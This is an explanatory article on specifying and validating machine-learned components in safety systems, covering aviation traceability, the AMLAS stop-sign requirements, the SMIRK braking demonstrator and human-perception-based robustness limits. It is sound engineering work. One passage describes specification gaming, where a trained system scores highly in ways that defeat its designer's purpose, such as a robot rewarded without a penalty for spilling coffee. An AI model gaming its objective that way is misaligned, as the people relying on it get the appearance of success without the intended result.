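# Specifying, reviewing and validating the intended behaviour of AI models in safety systems

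## What it means to specify and validate a learned component

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written instructions. Engineers now build such components into safety systems, which are systems that can harm people if they fail or that are meant to prevent harm. Examples include a component that finds stop signs in a camera image, one that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake for them, and a language model that decides which requests to refuse. Somebody first has to state what each component should achieve. This statement is the objective, and it may be a sentence, a number, a set of labelled pictures or a formula. The intent is what the responsible people wanted the objective to achieve, including anything they left unsaid.

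Specifying a component means stating an objective that captures the intent. Validating it means checking that the objective, and the behaviour it produces, match the intent. When the objective differs from the intent, a component can meet its objective in full and still hurt someone. Engineers found both tasks hard long before machine learning and developed a method for them, but that method only partly fits learned components.

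### From requirement to code

Civil aviation has an especially elaborate version of the conventional method. Certification authorities judge airborne software against DO-178C, which sorts software into five levels according to what its failure could do to the aircraft. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) reports that a team writing flight-control software at the top level has to satisfy 71 objectives, compared with 26 at the fourth level.

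At the top level, the team works down through four layers, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) lists as system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Every requirement must trace down to code and to a test, and every piece of code must trace back up to a requirement. The requirements are complete when all these links exist. If an assessor finds code that traces to no requirement, it counts against the team even when the code works. At each step down, somebody decides what a phrase means, and a reviewer who doubts the decision can find it and challenge it.

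Training a neural network removes the middle of this chain. Developers collect examples and choose a formula for error, and a training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights until the error is small. Nobody writes low-level requirements, and no single weight implements a particular requirement. This seems a bigger problem than the randomness Zietsman also stresses, which means that a language model that samples its words can answer the same prompt differently twice. A stop-sign detector with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same image every time, but its developers still can't trace a given weight to a requirement.

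The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their two labels. Some learning algorithms make this hard to guarantee.

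### "On the ground"

Developers accept this trade-off because learning works where people can collect examples of the right behaviour but cannot describe it precisely. Rob Ashmore, a fellow of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, makes this point in the University of York's *The importance of intent*, then shows how much description a simple phrase can need. His example is the requirement that thrust reversers, which turn an engine's thrust forward to slow an aircraft after landing, should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground.

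A programmer cannot directly code the condition that an aircraft is "on the ground". In a first attempt, engineers fit each main undercarriage leg with a switch that closes under weight, and the software treats the aircraft as on the ground when both switches are closed. But if one switch breaks, an aircraft standing on the runway no longer counts as on the ground. So the engineers add a second rule: one closed switch is enough if the wheel on that leg is turning above a set speed. However, a crosswind can make a pilot land banked, with the weight on one leg, and on a wet runway a tyre can slide over the water without turning. If both happen at once, neither rule detects that the aircraft is on the ground. Ashmore says the example could be extended further.

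Something similar happened at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain, and its right main landing gear touched down first. The left gear touched down nine seconds and about 750 metres later. The thrust reversers could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both sides were compressed. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft, could deploy only if that condition was met or the wheels on both sides were turning fast. The crew could not override these conditions. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into an embankment, and two people died. Investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, above all continuing a fast landing with a strong tailwind, and added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes.

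The lock-out was needed because a reverser that opens in flight can bring an aircraft down. The intent was to keep the reversers locked in the air but always available on the runway. The written conditions prevented deployment in flight, but made the reversers less dependable after landing.

Developers of a learned component would not write out the switch logic. Ashmore advises them to think through the intent anyway, even without the formal layers. A team lists the cases that the intent covers, such as failures and kinds of weather, and asks how the training data represent each one and how the tests address it. Data on some system failures are difficult, and sometimes unethical, to collect, but a team with such a list at least knows which cases it is missing.

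### Why "pedestrian" is harder

The aircraft example ends in quantities that a switch or a wheel sensor can measure, but many tasks for learned components can't be reduced to such quantities. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the French-Canadian research programme DEEL, describes this as a problem of "specifiability", the ability to capture the needs and constraints of a system. Its example is a pedestrian detector. The dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes anyone in a wheelchair. If the engineers write "person" instead, the word fits their intent, but they then have to define "person". The dictionary offers "human", which also needs a definition, and each further definition only replaces one word with another.

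Delseny and colleagues concede that any definition outside mathematics has this problem, but it matters more here because of what they call a semantic gap. The requirement is about humans, the component receives an image, and no series of smaller requirements connects the two.

Delseny and colleagues treat the training dataset as part of the specification because it can express intended behaviour that words cannot. The dataset must therefore be correct, complete and consistent, like any other requirement, and it should also represent the real environment. However, a dataset can introduce behaviour that nobody asked for. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that identified bears by the snow in the background. In aviation terms, this is extraneous code, but no assessor could find it by reading the code. Delseny and colleagues leave open how to find such additions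 and how to decide which ones to accept. They consider only supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that finishes before the system enters service, so their analysis does not cover components that learn from rewards or continue learning in use.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a component meets its objective as written, while validation means checking that the objective, and the behaviour it produces, match the intent.

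In a hypothetical case, the team building the pedestrian detector keeps the dictionary's definition of a pedestrian. Annotators draw boxes around people on foot and, following their instructions, leave wheelchair users unmarked. The detector must find 99 per cent of pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight. It finds 99.4 per cent on a test set labelled the same way, so it passes verification. The car then fails to brake for a woman in a wheelchair, which means the component has failed validation. A test set ten times larger would have made the team more confident but would not have exposed the fault, because its labels would have followed the same instructions.

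People use the two words loosely enough that one group of aviation specialists gave them up. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, explain the Overarching Properties, three properties that the group proposed as a sufficient basis for approving a system:

- Intent: the written record of the behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to that record, under foreseeable operating conditions.
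- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the record does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The third property applies directly to the bear and the snow. It can also hold when the others are in doubt. One case study that Daw and Holloway cite is of a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The assessors could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how representative the network's data were, but they did establish Innocuity.

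For the first property, Daw and Holloway define desired behaviour as the needs and constraints that stakeholders have expressed, including those from safety assessment and regulation. They assume that stakeholders know enough to express them, and require this assumption to be stated but not justified. The wheelchair case casts doubt on it, because nobody wanted a car that ignores wheelchair users, but perhaps nobody said so. Intent here includes what stakeholders leave unsaid, which makes validation harder and its result never quite final. As a partial check, the National Academies suggest having several teams develop the requirements independently and counting good agreement as a sign of validity. Disagreement is probably more informative, since teams with the same training can easily make the same omission.

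Carmakers also need to be careful with the word "intended". ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a road-vehicle standard on hazards that can arise without an equipment fault, defines "intended functionality" as the specified functionality. It notes that the behaviour a developer specifies may not match what the driver expects.

### Where people state the objective

Most projects state their objective in more than one place, and it can drift from the intent in each.

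The written requirement is what engineers and assessors read. It goes wrong when a boundary is badly drawn, as with "pedestrian", or when something is missing. ISO gives the example of adaptive cruise control with an incomplete specification of following distance, which makes the car drive too close to the one in front.

A learned component can meet an exact accuracy threshold and still be unsafe. A learning procedure usually minimises the average error, and it does so by giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. For example, if 100 of the 10,000 stop-sign images in a test set show snow on the sign, a detector that misses only those 100 scores 99 per cent. It would pass a 98 per cent threshold despite being useless in a snowstorm. For this reason, the National Academies would have engineers set the required accuracy for each scenario. A metric can also measure the wrong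 thing. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of social media platforms that train their recommendation systems to maximise engagement, such as time spent on the site, even though disinformation and extremist content can be highly engaging for some users.

Labelled data also set an objective, which is to respond as the labels do. The component therefore learns from labelling errors, such as a missing or misplaced box around an object, and from old habits reflected in the data. Rudner and Toner recount that Amazon trained a tool for rating résumés on those of people it had already hired, and the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but the data trained the tool to favour candidates similar to past ones.

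In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward function takes the place of labels. This formula scores the system's behaviour, and training maximises the score. Rudner and Toner imagine a robot that has to move a mug without breaking anything. Its designer might reward it for keeping its distance from other objects, and penalise it for being slow or for putting the mug in the wrong place. That formula includes no penalty for spilling the coffee. Researchers use the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system scores highly in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

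Finally, behaviour rules state in natural language how a language model should act. Developers may collect them in a long behaviour specification or put a few into a system prompt, the standing instructions for a deployed model. Zietsman observes that a developer can deploy such a prompt without defining success, how anyone will check the outputs, or what the model may refuse. Zietsman gives "Review outputs before accepting them" as an example of a rule that is present but inadequate, because it does not specify what the reviewer should look for or what should happen when an output falls short. Safety rules have the same weakness. For example, two careful graders could disagree about whether a rule against helping people to make weapons allows a model to explain to a history student how a medieval crossbow worked.

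These statements can also contradict one another within a project. The requirement may cover all persons, while the annotators' instructions cover only people on foot. The detector will then learn the annotators' definition, because training uses the labels, not the requirement.

### Three defects in wording

A statement is ambiguous when a competent person could reasonably interpret it in two or more distinct ways. "The system shall warn the driver of a pedestrian and brake within one second" is ambiguous because the one second could start at the detection or at the warning. Each interpretation is precise, so choosing one removes the ambiguity.

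A statement is vague when it has no sharp boundary. "The detector shall work in heavy rain" has one main reading, but it doesn't define where heavy rain begins. Such a requirement needs a measurable limit or, where no measurement fits, a set of examples that people have judged.

A statement is incomplete when it omits a case that the intent covers. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the system cannot handle because the specification leaves it out. Rereading the statement will not reveal the gap, so somebody has to look for missing cases, as Ashmore did with the weather.

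The labels are not always easy to apply. Delseny and colleagues call "person" ambiguous, though by these definitions much of the problem is that it is vague. In the wheelchair case, "a person going on foot" has none of the three defects. It is clear but wrong, and they remark in a footnote that such a specification is better called invalid.

### The order of the work

The team first writes the objective, usually starting from a hazard, and the AMLAS method for assuring machine-learning components applies at this step. They then anchor the objective in human criteria: what people can perceive, what a careful person would do, and what the people affected need or will accept. Next, colleagues who did not write the objective review it and look for other ways to read it. The team then tests the component against the objective and the objective against the intent. Finally, they document the evidence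 in the form that the relevant standards require. Review comes before testing because an ambiguity found on paper takes an afternoon to fix, while one found after training can mean labelling the data again. Few teams will go through the sequence only once, since they have to revise the wording whenever a test uncovers an unforeseen case.

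## Turning a hazard into a requirement a model can be tested against

The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) as guidance in 2021 and as a journal article in 2025. The method has six stages, from scoping the safety work to deploying the trained model. The first two produce the written objective. In stage 1, engineers give the learned component a safety requirement that would apply however the component was built. In stage 2, they translate it into measurable requirements that the model can be tested against. AMLAS deals mainly with supervised learning, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to systems that learn from rewards.

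### Stage 1: a requirement on the component

Engineers start with the safety requirements for the whole system, which come from a hazard analysis, and with descriptions of the operating environment, the system and the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) advises them to look at what surrounds the component before deciding how well it must perform. The model's requirements can be less strict if a second, conventional sensor would catch the same error. A person checking the output may also allow less strict requirements, although people tend to trust automation too much. The system requirements must also state how much risk is acceptable. The guidance lists three sources for this figure: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of experts and users.

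*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, uses the example of a car that must obey stop signs. If its detector misses a sign, the car may drive into a junction at speed. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide that figure by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. But the camera captures each sign in many frames, and the braking software does not need a detection in all of them, so the engineers work out how many it does need. They use the car's top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad surface to set the distance at which the sign must be detected.

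False detections are also dangerous, because a car that stops for no reason invites a collision from behind. So are misplaced ones: a sign on a motorway exit applies only to the cars that are leaving. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

- SR1: the detector correctly detects a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
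- SR2: in each frame, the probability of detecting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1 per cent.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

None of these requirements is specific to machine learning, and a detector made of hand-written rules would have to meet them too. Paterson and colleagues list the factors behind the figures but do not publish the arithmetic, so a reader can't check why SR1 requires 95 per cent rather than 90. The figures also depend heavily on the rest of the car. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a detector at the limit of SR2 would produce about 18 false stop signs a minute. That is tolerable only if the braking software waits for several detections before it acts.

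### Stage 2: a requirement on the model

For each frame, the model returns a set of rectangles, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. The test data contain the same frames with boxes drawn around the real signs. The requirements in stage 2 therefore have to be about boxes. AMLAS calls for at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, which means keeping up that performance when conditions vary. For the stop-sign detector they are:

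- MLR1: the mean average precision for stop signs is at least 0.90.
- MLR2: the detector meets MLR1 across a listed range of weather, light and damage.

Mean average precision depends on a rule for whether a predicted box counts as correct. The rule uses intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, they share two thirds of a box and together cover four thirds, so they score 0.5. Developers often take 0.5 as the minimum for a correct detection.

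Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold a box must meet for the system to accept it. With a strict threshold, the system accepts few boxes and most of them are right, so precision is high and recall is low. Relaxing the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

Average precision summarises this trade-off over all possible thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a test set contains five signs and the model predicts five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and right, and the model misses the fifth sign. At the four correct boxes, precision is 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, and each adds a fifth to recall, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.71. The "mean" in mean average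 precision is taken over the object classes, and in some versions also over several minimum values of intersection over union. MLR1 covers a single class and does not fix the minimum, which is one of several points that readers could interpret differently.

### What the translation loses

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 frames, each with one stop sign within 80 metres. It finds the sign in 920 of them, makes no false detections, and predicts nothing at any level of confidence in the other 80. Its precision is perfect up to a recall of 92 per cent, where the precision-recall curve ends, so its average precision is 0.92. The detector passes MLR1 but fails SR1, which required it to find the sign in 950 frames.

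The requirement's limit and its measure are both at fault. Precision is never above 1, so average precision can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches, and a score of 0.90 can't establish a detection rate of 95 per cent. Raising the limit to 0.95 would fix that, but not the second problem, which is that average precision covers every confidence threshold and a car on the road uses only one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports on a pedestrian detector whose average precision was 0.92 on images in which the pedestrian was entering or leaving the camera's view. At the threshold the system used, the detector found only 78 per cent of those pedestrians.

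MLR1 fits SR2 no better. If 1,000 frames without a stop sign were added to the test set, another detector could report a false sign in 50 of them and still have an average precision of 1.0, provided it found every real sign and was always less confident in the false ones. If the car's confidence threshold is low enough to accept those 50 boxes, the false-detection rate is 5 per cent, five times the limit. Precision also depends on how many empty frames the test set contains. Most frames from a real drive contain no stop sign, whereas 97 per cent of the images in Borg and colleagues' final test set contained a pedestrian.

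For SR3, the measure is too strict about sideways error and far too loose about error in distance. A stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide, so a box that is a third of a width off to the side is wrong by only 25 centimetres. But for a sign 80 metres away, a box with the right centre can be 29 per cent too small in each dimension and still score 0.5. A car that estimated distance from the size of the box alone would place that sign at 113 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres by that method, the box would need to score about 0.97.

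The measure also gives every error the same weight. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) criticises accuracy, precision and recall in general for this, and Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph sign, where reading it as 30 matters less than reading it as 70. For stop signs, a miss at 79 metres may be harmless if the next frame corrects it, but missing the sign in every frame over the last 40 metres could be fatal.

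Paterson and colleagues write that justifying the 0.90 threshold requires showing that the detector satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. They describe part of this work, calculating distances from the video images in the development data and comparing them with the overlap scores. For a full justification, the team would also have to fix the confidence threshold that the car will use, show that recall at that threshold is at least 95 per cent for signs within 80 metres, and count false detections in a set of frames without a stop sign that roughly matches what a car meets on the road. For position, Paterson and colleagues propose to show that a box that fails on overlap also fails on distance. But safety depends on showing that every box more than 1.2 metres out fails on overlap, because otherwise a misplaced sign can count as correct.

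AMLAS also requires the team to validate the translated requirements against the original ones. The two common methods it lists are review by domain experts and simulation of a system that meets the translated requirements. Simulation is most useful with a detector that only just complies, like the one that finds 920 signs in 1,000, because a better detector would not show whether the limit is too low.

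A team that has done all this has tested SR1 to SR3 directly, so MLR1 seems to add nothing as a condition for acceptance. Average precision is still useful during development for ranking many candidate models before the team has chosen a threshold, which is how Borg and colleagues use it. The AMLAS guidance warns that relying too much on one measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

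### Weather, light and damage

MLR2 depends on a list of conditions. Rain and fog each have four levels from none to high, glare is absent or comes from one of three angles, and the ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The sign can be unobscured, 10 per cent obscured or 50 per cent obscured, and its damage can be absent, minor or severe. These levels make 1,728 combinations. Domain experts set the bounds, and the safety case has to justify the choice of features. An average over all the combinations could conceal a detector's failure in dense fog, as with the snow-covered signs in the first section. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), a study of industry practice, reports that some practitioners stress the need for accuracy by day, by night and in fog, and for different kinds of road user.

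Some of the York researchers now think that robustness should be part of each performance requirement rather than a separate one. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose attaching each performance requirement to an explicitly bounded set of conditions, so that a team can test the detector on each set and trace a failure to a particular set. They apply this to faults that degrade a camera image, such as a scratched lens or a misaligned sensor. Engineers list the faults in five groups, give each fault a few discrete states, rule out impossible combinations, and write one requirement for each remaining combination.

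The drawback is the number of rows. The five groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in all, without combining faults from different groups. Combining all five groups would give about 80 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave it to future work to decide which rows matter most, and their expert judgements are illustrative. The form of the requirement still seems right. A team could use it for the dozen conditions it fears most and keep a general clause like MLR2 for the rest.

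### "If and only if" in SMIRK

SMIRK is an open-source demonstrator of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, built by Swedish research institutes and companies to run in a driving simulator. Its operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. A radar tracks objects ahead. When it calculates that the car will hit one within four seconds, a learned component uses the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian.

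The system's main safety requirement is to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which addresses two hazards. Missing a pedestrian may well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for nothing, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. They therefore split the requirement in two. The learned component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar returns a time to collision of less than four seconds, and it must reject false-positive input that does not resemble the training data.

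The second of these is narrower than "only if", because it doesn't cover a false alarm caused by an image that resembles the training data. The limit on false positives per image, one of the six numerical requirements that follow, partly makes up for this. Several of the six adapt work from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which considers a self-driving car approaching a crossing.

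| What SMIRK's component must achieve | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy | An illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study |
| Produce no more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | Inspired by the same study |
| In 99% of sequences of five images, taken at ten a second, miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
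| Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Process at least ten images a second | Faster processing would barely shorten the braking distance |

Four robustness requirements accompany them. The component has to perform in every situation within the operating domain and identify pedestrians whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. It is not designed to identify people sitting or lying on the road. Two of the four requirements resulted from a formal inspection of the requirements.

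These requirements are closer to the hazards than MLR1 is, because they set separate limits for missed pedestrians, false alarms and position errors. The figures are less convincing. The AMLAS guidance gives 93 per cent only as an example of a performance requirement. Borg and colleagues adopted it and say they validated it empirically, in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. But their component scored above 94 per cent on the final test data, so its success does little to show whether a component scoring exactly 93 per cent would also succeed.

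Gauerhof and colleagues explain their figures more fully. They assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. Because they give their reasoning, a reader can check it. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and covers only 25 metres while braking. The other 25 metres would allow a second and a half for detection and decision, which may be sensible, but they don't include this in the calculation. They base their limit of one miss in five frames on the frame rate and on the next component, which ignores changes that last a single frame. They justify the 50 centimetres only by saying that it leaves a sufficient safety margin.

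A number borrowed from one system can mean something different in another. In SMIRK, five frames last half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. The camera at the crossing takes 30 frames a second, so five frames there last a sixth of a second.

A figure can also change between the requirement and the test. The fourth requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of the sequences, but the results tables use a limit of 3 per cent. On the final test data, the complete component had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of the sequences. Borg and colleagues record this as a pass, although it exceeds the 1 per cent limit in their requirement.

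The results also show a trade-off between the two halves of "if and only if". On the final test data, the pedestrian detector alone produced too many false positives, at 0.21 per cent of images within 80 metres. Adding a second network that rejects unfamiliar images cut this to 0.015 per cent, but that network also rejected real people, which raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. Both miss rates are within the 7 per cent limit, so the requirements permit the trade-off without establishing that it makes the car safer. Most of the remaining false positives were real children in the distance whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the true ones, so braking for them would have been correct.

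### Working down from an acceptable risk

In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) acknowledge that AMLAS, which Hawkins helped to write, offers no detailed method for defining these requirements or judging whether they are good enough. They add that high recall alone does not mean a component is safe.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), written at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives a method for deriving the figure. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. An earlier safety assessment allowed the sign detection a failure probability of at most 4 in 10,000 per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the probability of failing to confirm a sign that is there can be at most 2 in 10,000 per sign.

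The system has time to examine 12 images before it must warn the pilot, and it confirms a sign when at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails when the model misses the sign in seven or more. If the model misses it in any one image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent of one another, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

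This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, or a recall of at least 0.9. At a miss rate of 0.1, the probability is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. A recall of 0.9 is ordinary for a modern detector, and it is enough here only because the system needs only six detections in 12 images.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Successive images of the same sign are nearly identical, so a model that misses a faded sign once will probably miss it again. Suppose one sign in ten is faded, and the model misses faded signs in all 12 images but detects every other sign in every image. Its miss rate per image is exactly 0.1, as required, yet it fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget. SR1 has the same weakness, since the missing 5 per cent of frames could all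 belong to the same few signs.

Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but says the independence assumption serves only to set the requirement. To verify the requirement, a team has to use realistic image sequences and test the limits for both whole signs and single images. This is a fair answer, but it means that the safety claim depends on the whole-sign test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, a team would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a failure. Pai estimates that testing the limit for single images takes at least 26,393 independent samples, and 12 frames of one sign don't count as 12 independent samples. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

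Other recent work starts from the shortage of data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats the complete failure to detect an object as a separate kind of event, because its consequences are the worst, and calls for any failure rate estimated from limited data to be stated with its uncertainty. *CODEI* (2025) describes a detector by its rates of missed and false detections, each given as a range, for every class of object and every environment. A team could write SR1 and SR2 in this form with little change, and require the whole range to lie on the safe side of the limit.

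### The choices at each step

| Decision | Option | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the acceptable risk | An existing system | It provides a measured baseline |
| | A safety standard | Assessors already accept it |
| | Experts and users | They can judge a task that has no predecessor |
| What to count | Single frames | Data are plentiful and tests are quick |
| | Whole encounters with a sign or person | This is the unit in which harm occurs |
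| Measure | Average precision | It ranks models before anyone has set a confidence threshold |
| | Log-average miss rate, which averages misses over a range of false-positive rates | It is common in the car industry, so results are easy to compare |
| | Misses, false detections and position errors at the threshold in use | They match the safety requirements one for one |
| Origin of the limit | An earlier project | It is cheap and allows comparison |
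| | Braking distance and frame rate | Anyone can check the arithmetic |
| | A risk budget | It links the model's error rate to the hazard |
| Conditions | One general clause | It is short and covers the whole operating domain |
| | A separate requirement for each set of conditions | A failure in one set remains visible |

There is a strong case for testing a component that brakes a car by counting whole encounters and measuring each kind of error at the threshold in use, even though this requires more data. It is less clear how to set the limit. A risk budget looks the most rigorous, but its result is only as good as the probabilities that go into it, and a team building something new may have to guess several of them. Braking distance gives a firmer figure for how far away the detector must work, but not for how often it may fail. A team will probably need both, and should record any borrowed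 figure as provisional.

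## Using human perception to set the required range of conditions

For MLR2, the stop-sign detector's robustness requirement, domain experts decided how much fog, glare and damage the detector had to cope with. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) have tried to measure such limits instead, in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They start from the rule that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's either. They show people degraded pictures, find the point where people start to make more mistakes, and require the component to maintain its performance up to that point.

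An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020), shows the kind of failure they had in mind. It tested YOLOv4, then a leading object detector, on a street scene with and without random noise too faint for a person to see. With the noise, YOLOv4 labelled a sign as a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the clean picture, but this improvement is not reassuring, since nothing visible had changed. The 2022 method extends the idea to changes that people can see and still cope with, such as frost.

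### Choosing changes from a hazard checklist

The team must first decide which changes to test. Hu and colleagues use CV-HAZOP, a public checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. A HAZOP, or hazard and operability analysis, is an established method in safety engineering. Analysts divide a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm could follow.

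*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues) applied this to vision by following information from the light source, through the air and off the objects in the scene, into the camera and then the algorithm. Anything that loses information along the way counts as a hazard. Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, some of which had several meanings and others none. The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

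One entry combines "less" with the focusing of the camera. The depth of field is smaller than expected, so the edges of objects look smooth. Hu and colleagues trace defocus blur to this entry. They count 1,470 entries, probably because their annotated copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* gives each consequence its own row. They kept 954 after removing the rows about the algorithm, the number of cameras and anything that unfolds over time, because a single altered image cannot represent these.

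They then looked at 50 ready-made image transformations from a software library and a robustness benchmark. Of these, 45 matched a hazard, and 31 of those could produce a continuous range of changes. Several transformations often matched the same row, so they kept one per row. This left eight: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise (random speckle), and shifts in the red, green and blue channels.

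Eight transformations are few for a checklist of 954 rows, even if one kind of blur represents several neighbouring rows. None of the eight simulates reflections inside the lens or objects that partly hide one another, though the checklist includes both. The choice of tests depends at least as much on what the software can do as on the hazards. A team that uses the method should therefore list the rows that have no transformation, since those will need real photographs or staged scenes. *What to Check* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) continues the group's work on this step and is about choosing transformations systematically.

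### Scoring how much an image has changed

The settings of a transformation are a poor guide to its effect on a viewer. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while the same setting on an already bright photograph can wash the car out. Hu and colleagues therefore state their limits in terms of a visual-change score, which compares the altered image *x′* with the original *x*:

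$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the information a person could extract from the original image survives in the altered version. The calculation splits both images into bands of coarser and finer detail and treats the damage in each band as fading plus random noise. It then adds more noise to represent the human visual system and works out how much information remains. A VIF of 1 means no information is lost, and a value above 1 means the change has improved the image. A second measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, identifies changes that nobody can see.

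A poster by Hu, Marsso and colleagues illustrates the scale with one photograph under increasing frost. A trace of frost scores 0.005, heavy frost through which people can still recognise the object scores 0.71, and frost so heavy that they no longer can scores 0.96.

VIF treats image damage as fading and noise, so it works for blur, brightness and frost but cannot score changes in geometry, such as a sign that is rotated, far away or half hidden behind a van. It also needs a clean version of the same frame for comparison, which a car driving through real frost does not have. A team can therefore use the score to build tests, but not to detect when a car on the road has left the tested range.

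### Two requirements

The first requirement, correctness-preservation, concerns right answers. Let *f* be the component, *f\** the correct labels, *m* a performance measure such as accuracy, and *P<sub>X</sub>* the distribution of original images. *P<sub>T,t<sub>c</sub></sub>* is the distribution of transformed images whose visual-change score is at most *t<sub>c</sub>*, the highest score at which people are still as accurate as before. The requirement is

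$$m(f, f^*, P_{T,t_c}) \ge m(f, f^*, P_X)$$

In words, the component must be at least as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.

The second, prediction-preservation, concerns stable answers. Here *s* is the share of images to which the component gives the same label before and after the change, and *t<sub>p</sub>* is the highest score at which people still keep to their answers. Even a tiny change flips a few labels, so perfect stability would be too much to ask. Hu and colleagues instead compare the whole range with the least-altered images, whose scores are at most a small value *ε*:

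$$s(f, P_{T,t_p}) \ge s(f, P_{T,\varepsilon})$$

They illustrate both requirements with three photographs, each altered to two levels of brightness. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, correctly labels one of the three originals and two of the six altered versions. Its accuracy is one third in both cases, so it meets the first requirement. It fails the second because it keeps its original label on all three of the less-altered images (100 per cent) but on only five of the six altered images overall (83 per cent).

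Each requirement rules out a problem that the other allows. A component can keep its accuracy while recognising different objects before and after the change, or it can make the same mistakes both times. The second requirement also needs no correct labels, so a team can check it on unlabelled footage from the roads where the car will drive.

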